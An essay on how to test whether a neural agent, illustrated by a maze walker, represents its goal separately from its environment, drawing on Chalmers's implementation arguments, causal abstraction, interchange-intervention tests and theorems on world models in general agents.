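In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that an ordinary rock implements every finite automaton, a machine with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the argument and replies to it.

Take a machine that alternates between states A and B. Watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07 and call its physical conditions in the seven successive minutes s1 to s7. The rock never returns to exactly the same condition, so these do not overlap. Now define

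a = s1 or s3 or s5 or s7, and b = s2 or s4 or s6

If a stands for A and b stands for B, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the machine does. The same method works for any other machine of this kind. The match comes entirely from the translation, as it does with an unrestricted alignment map.

Chalmers replies that "A leads to B" is a claim about what would happen whenever the system was in A, however it got there. The rock went from a to b once, and in slightly different surroundings it might have done something else. If the machine's rules also include "C leads to D", the rock needs a condition that stands for C and would lead to one that stands for D, even if the machine never enters C in those seven minutes. Putnam matched the rock to only one of the machine's possible histories, which isn't enough to match the machine itself.

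This reply supports testing unseen combinations, because the claim that a network computes Planner(G, W) covers what it would do for every pairing of a value of G with a value of W. If training never paired the key with maze 2, the diagram still specifies an output for that pairing, just as the machine still has a rule for C. A network that gives the wrong output for that pairing doesn't compute the function in the diagram, no matter how many other swaps it passes.

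### Recombining the parts of a state

A requirement about what would happen in other circumstances is easy to meet on its own. Chalmers shows that a system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no input. The clock goes reliably through a sequence of states, and each dial setting provides a spare sequence for states that the automaton did not reach.

Inputs make the task harder, because the next state must be right for every input. But a system that already gives the right outputs can meet this requirement if it has a dial and a complete record of its past inputs. For example, one device might output 0 for every input, while another checks whether its input is prime and then outputs 0 either way. With a dial and a record of its inputs, the first device counts as an implementation of the second. Its record determines which state the prime tester would be in, so the translation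 can map the record to that state.

Chalmers therefore turns to machines whose states have several parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the system must respond correctly to every combination of the parts' values. Suppose a system has three parts and each stores its own record of the inputs. If we combine one part from one history with two parts from another, the next state will usually be wrong, because the contents of one part don't affect the others. The system could avoid this by copying all three records into every part at every step, but it would triple in size each time. After 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger.

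A goal swap is a recombination of this kind. It takes one part of the agent's state from one run and the rest from another. With three goals and three mazes there are nine combined states, and the condition covers all nine, regardless of which occurred in training. The condition therefore supports grade 2 tests. It supports a grade 3 test only if the claim extends to the new maze, for example if the claim is that W can represent any maze of a type that includes the new one, rather than only the three listed.

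The network with six memorised answers fails the condition because it gets three of the nine states wrong. If we trained the same kind of network on all nine pairings, it would have nine pair units and pass every swap among them, but it would still have no general method for finding a route. Chalmers saw a related gap and suggested requiring a uniform mechanism behind each of the machine's rules, but left open how to define "uniform". A tester can look for such a mechanism by using new mazes, because nine stored answers don't cover a tenth pairing.

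One can object to making so much depend on what would have happened. Chalmers mentions Maudlin's argument that blocking a currently idle connection should not change a system's conscious experience, even though it changes what the system would do. Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* also disputes Chalmers's position. The objection is a serious problem for theories of experience, because experience is supposed to occur at a particular moment. It has less force against a claim about goals, since part of what we mean by saying an agent has the goal "key" is that it would take another route if the key were somewhere else.

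### Room for mistakes

Another argument for the requirement draws on work about representation. Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, considers networks that form clusters of activations as they learn to classify samples. Such a network sometimes classifies new samples correctly because they fall into the same clusters as training samples that share a relevant property with them. Shea argues that we can explain this success only by saying that the clusters represent the property. If a network has merely fitted its training data, there is no such success to explain.

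An old story, which the researchers never published, illustrates the difference. A network learned to distinguish photographs with camouflaged tanks from photographs without them, then failed badly on a new batch. The tank photographs had all been taken in the morning and the others in the afternoon, and the network had learned to respond to the light.

However, a thing that represents must also be able to misrepresent. On Shea's account, a new sample can fall into the wrong cluster, and the network then represents it as having a property it lacks. So a single failure on a new combination doesn't show that there was no goal variable. The agent described earlier writes "coin" into its goal site when the walls are an unfamiliar colour, whatever its instruction. It is natural to say that its goal variable has the wrong value, because copied goals still work in the new maze and so give us a standard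 for calling the value wrong. If copied goals failed in every new maze, we would have much less reason to describe the failures as errors in a general-purpose goal.

### Implementing an algorithm and explaining behaviour

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues deny that generalization is part of implementation. On their definition, a system implements an algorithm if we can recode its variables reversibly and then group them so that they respond to interventions as the algorithm's variables do. The definition doesn't specify which recodings are allowed, and they are willing to accept it even if every reversible recoding is allowed. Sutter and colleagues' theorem implies that nearly every network would then implement every algorithm for its task.

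They reach this position from the view that a causal explanation shows how to control a system and what would happen if things were different. A suitable recoding does this for every question that arises from the algorithm, and it also lets us set one variable while leaving the others alone. Someone who objects that the network doesn't really work that way has to say what is missing.

Their example is the earlier task of judging whether two pairs, here one of shapes and one of faces, stand in the same relation. The obvious algorithm compares the shapes, compares the faces and then compares the two results. Another circuit could have two internal variables. D1 records whether the shapes match, and D2 computes the final answer directly from all four objects. The output copies D2.

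Nothing in this circuit stores whether the faces match, but they match exactly when D1 and D2 agree, so a recoding can supply the missing variable. To set "the shapes match" to true, we fix D1 at "yes" and rewire D2 so that its value depends only on whether the faces match. With these rather elaborate interventions, the circuit implements the obvious algorithm.

Many people would say that an agent doesn't have a separate goal if the interventions fail on unseen combinations of goal and environment. Geiger and colleagues trace this reaction to our standards for good explanations. We rarely want to explain only one fixed list of inputs and outputs. We see a small sample of what an agent does and want to predict the rest, including what it will do after further training. The task is usually open-ended too.

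Suppose a child does well with shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying that the child uses the obvious algorithm. If the child can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one, we should expect success when arrows replace the faces, because the child only has to feed "up" and "down" into an existing comparison. If the child fails, Geiger and colleagues say, the original test did not measure the competence we had in mind. The internal state we took to mean "same" means, at best, "same" within a limited domain.

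For an agent, the new maze takes the place of the arrows. Passing swap tests on familiar combinations can show that the network implements a split between goal and environment on those inputs. The split explains the agent's competence only if the agent can feed a new maze into the same planner. The network with six memorised answers implements the split on its training combinations, but this doesn't help us predict its answers on the other three.

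This separates two questions that people easily confuse, but it requires us to choose which recodings to allow. If we allow every recoding, "this agent has a separate goal" is true of almost any competent agent, so it is no reason for reassurance or alarm. Restricting the recodings makes the statement informative, but we then have to justify the restriction. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction to vary with the kind of system and the task.

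Their view also has to allow for imperfect diagrams. A complicated diagram that includes all of a network's mistakes fits the network better than a simple one, but the simple one may predict more and lets us count the mistakes as mistakes. So a split can still be useful if a few swaps fail. Systematic failure on new pairings of goal and environment is a more serious problem, because predicting those pairings was the main reason to prefer the simple diagram.

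### A split with its limits stated

The child's "same" within a limited domain suggests a compromise, where a tester may claim a split for a narrow range of inputs if the claim states that range. The commenter who wanted to add "x1 = x2" to Jørgensen's diagram made a similar argument. Models often learn mechanisms that work on nearly all the inputs they meet but fail on examples that are easy to construct. We still want to explain the typical behaviour, and stating the condition lets us do so without claiming that the behaviour always holds.

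Many scientific laws have such conditions, so the proposal is reasonable. But a split requires the domain to include every pairing of its goals and environments, because a goal swap can combine any goal in the domain with any environment in it. Jørgensen's inputs, (0,0) and (1,1), leave out two pairings, (1,0) and (0,1), and the wrong diagram fails on both.

The six trained pairings of the three-by-three example don't form a full grid either. The largest grids inside them have one goal in two mazes or two goals in one maze, so the goal and the maze never both vary. No domain chosen from the trained pairings can therefore give that network a meaningful split. In the earlier example with two goals and four mazes, training included both goals in mazes 2 and 3, so a tester could claim a split for those two mazes only. Extending the claim to maze 1, where training never used the key, would add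 an unseen combination to the domain.

### Sorting inputs by whether they can be swapped

A tester could find the domain with the method of Li and colleagues. They join two inputs when swaps between them succeed in both directions, then look for groups in which at least 98% of pairs are joined. They then train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to each group. Their results include one domain worth stating and another that is nearly worthless.

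Li and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B-Instruct lists of ten short statements, such as one about John filling a cup with beer, and asked about one of them. They tested whether the model finds the statement by its position in the list. Swaps succeeded in both directions for only 24% of pairs of inputs, but the method found a large group of inputs, mainly questions about the first three positions and the last one. On new lists, IIA was 90% for inputs selected by a classifier that used only the position, and 98% for inputs selected by one that used the model's internal features.

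The position varies within this group, so the swaps could have shown the hypothesis to be false. Anyone can also check whether a question belongs to the domain without making a swap, which prevents a tester from grouping the successful swaps afterwards and calling them a domain. But the new lists were of the same kind as the old ones, so the result doesn't show that the domain would have the same boundary for other kinds of text.

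In the other case, Li and colleagues looked in Llama-3.1-8B for directions that carry the language spoken in a city but not its country, continent or time zone. The IIA on held-out swaps was only 14.3%. Sorting the cities produced an English-speaking group and a Spanish-speaking group, each with an IIA of about 98%. But the swaps within the English-speaking group replaced English with English, so copying a site with no influence on the answer would also have passed. The researchers conclude that the directions separate a few large languages and do not represent language in general. A goal test restricted to runs with the instruction "coin" would have the same flaw, because every swap would replace the goal "coin" with itself.

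When a diagram holds only on a narrow domain, revising the diagram is sometimes better than reporting the domain. In the logic task, the two groups differed in whether "o1 and o2" was true. Li and colleagues added this as a variable, found a site where swapping it worked almost perfectly, and repeated the procedure on an earlier site, which revealed o1 as another variable. This gave them the whole formula, (o1 and o2) or o3, and evidence that the network did not use the equivalent formula (o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3). Similarly, if goal swaps succeed within each maze but fail between mazes, a tester could report a separate domain for every maze, but adding an arrow from the picture to the goal would probably be more informative.

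The researchers mostly tested hypotheses with one variable at a time, and they warn that large groups may be hard to find when variables interact. A split has at least two variables, and the planner is supposed to handle their interaction.

### What other restrictions exclude

Many researchers prefer to prevent empty claims by restricting the alignment map. In the oldest restriction discussed here, Chalmers requires each variable to occupy its own region. He shows that without this requirement, a machine with several parts is no harder to implement than one whose states have no parts, because every part can be recovered from the state of the whole system by an arbitrary translation. The unrestricted maps of Sutter and colleagues allow the same freedom. But the requirement also excludes variables that share neurons, such as those that DAS can find only after a rotation. Chalmers allows that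 a weaker form of independence might be enough.

Linear maps permit such rotations but exclude the recoding that turns D1 and D2 into "the faces match", because that variable is 1 when D1 and D2 agree and 0 when they differ, and no linear function of the two takes those values. Linear maps may also exclude genuine variables. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its place in the sequence in the vector's magnitude. They knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, so the risk may be small for those models.

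A preference for simple algorithms has a different justification. Learning systems often find compact solutions, so a compact description is more likely to match what the system does. But it can still be wrong. The networks trained on coloured digits learned to follow the colour, which is no more complicated than following the shape.

Identifiability conditions concern how far the evidence determines a representation and which differences between representations it leaves open. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, study representations made of blocks of coordinates, one block per concept. They prove that recoding each block internally and reordering the coordinates damages no causal abstraction built on the blocks, provided we keep track of which coordinates belong to which concept. Every other reversible recoding damages at least one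 such abstraction, though it may leave others intact.

One of their examples translates easily into mazes. Let the goal g be 0 for the coin and 1 for the key, and let the maze e be 0 or 1. Instead of storing g and e, a network stores

y1 = 0 if g = e, and 1 otherwise; y2 = e

This code has lost no information, but y1 is not a goal. If the source is the key in maze 0, where y1 = 1, and the base is the coin in maze 1, where y1 = 1 and y2 = 1, copying y1 changes nothing and the agent still goes for the coin. Swaps always succeed within one maze but always produce the wrong goal between the two mazes. To set the goal to "key", a tester would first have to check which maze the agent was in.

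| Requirement | What it excludes | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| A separate region for each variable | Arbitrary global maps, but also variables that share neurons | Memorised answers with separate goal units |
| Linear map | Maps that compute the answer themselves, but also any genuine non-linear code | Parasite features and memorised answers |
| Simplicity | Elaborate maps and diagrams full of exceptions | Simple rules that are wrong, such as the colour rule |
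| One block per concept | Codes that mix the goal with the maze | Blocks that work only in familiar pairings |
| Success on unseen combinations | Memorised answers and goals tied to familiar mazes | Flexible maps and parasites that generalize |

No restriction on the map can expose the network with six memorised answers, because its goal occupies three ordinary neurons, which the tester copies without any recoding. The fault is in how later units use the goal, and only a new pairing of goal and environment reveals it. Testing unseen combinations still cannot replace a restriction on the map, because a sufficiently flexible map can supply an ability that the network lacks.

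### Does competence across many goals settle the matter?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove part of the claim that an agent able to achieve many different goals must have a separate model of its world. If the whole claim held, nobody would need to test for such a model. Their proof assumes a world with a finite number of states and fixed rules, in which the agent sees everything and can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that for every goal made of up to n subgoals in sequence, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

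Let P be the probability that a given action leads from one particular state to another. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can then calculate an estimate of P whose error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for n = 101 and 0.024 for n = 1,001. The method gives the agent either-or goals. For example, the agent might have to choose between a plan that succeeds if a sticky door opens at most 50 times in 100 attempts and one that succeeds if it opens more often. The choice shows which outcome is more likely, and varying the threshold of 50 shows where the agent's choice switches.

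Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes are an exception, because their choices need not reveal anything about the probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered an accurate model even though the agent failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to less general agents and to worlds the agent sees only in part. Its proof needs only goals made up of two different subgoals.

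None of this shows a split, because the theorem concerns the agent's policy, the function from its history and goal to its next action. A huge table with an entry for every history and goal could have the same policy without an internal variable for the goal or a planner. The world model would exist in the pattern of the table's entries, and an observer would recover it by comparing them. Richens and colleagues say that they prove the model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. The observer also supplies the goal, so the proof doesn't depend on finding it inside the agent.

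The theorem also keeps the world fixed while the goals vary. An agent with an outdated table could be excellent at every goal until someone crossed the corridors. Richens and colleagues combine their theorem with earlier work by Richens and Everitt and conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in one environment. If two features of a world always change together, an agent can plan well without knowing which affects the other, until something changes one of them directly. Competence with many goals is therefore weak evidence that swaps into new mazes will work.

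Richens and colleagues also object to how interpretability researchers often show that an agent has a world model, which is by altering its internal state and checking that its behaviour changes appropriately. They say this risks circular reasoning, because an agent that responds well to such interventions must already have a causal model. A swap test avoids this problem because it measures whether agents respond well instead of assuming that they do, and in many of the experiments described above they did not.

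### Matching the claim to the evidence

Much of the disagreement so far comes from using the phrase "has a separate goal" for claims of very different strength. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers should say which causal quantity they are estimating, which interventions they used and which other explanations fit the same results. They sort claims into three levels, and evidence at one level does not justify a claim at the next. The levels are associations, effects of interventions, and what would have happened in a particular case under a different intervention.

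Their main example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. If a classifier can predict refusals from a layer's activations, the layer contains information about refusal, but the model may not use it. If changing the activations produces refusals, the change has that effect under the tested conditions. This doesn't show that the researchers have found the refusal mechanism, or that the change will work against new attempts to get round the model's safeguards. The same distinctions apply to the maze walker.

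| Evidence | What it supports | What needs more |
|---|---|---|
| A probe reads "coin" or "key" from a site | The site contains information about the instruction | The agent uses this information |
| Swaps on familiar combinations give the predicted moves | Copying this site redirects the agent in the tested conditions | The site holds a goal that also works in new mazes |
| In one run, a certain change would have sent the agent to the key | That change would have worked in that run | It would work in other runs |

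Reaching a higher level does not by itself let us extend findings from familiar inputs to new ones. Even if we knew exactly what would have happened in one run, we could not infer what would happen in others without assuming something about how the system works.

Joshi and colleagues also argue that what we can discover depends on what we can vary. A magnetised iron filing looks and weighs the same as an ordinary one, and the difference shows only when someone brings a magnet near. Similarly, we can't tell whether a model represents the sentiment of a text separately from its topic if the two always change together. For the same reason, if small objects are the goal only in dark mazes, no number of swaps among those runs can distinguish "small object" from "small object in the dark".

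Joshi and colleagues allow assumptions as long as researchers state them, so this advice does not forbid every prediction about an untested case. A tester whose swaps used only familiar combinations can report that copying the site redirects the agent in those combinations. To claim more, the tester needs either successful swaps in new combinations or a reason to believe that the planner has a form that would make the result hold there too, such as one of those in the theorems on new combinations.
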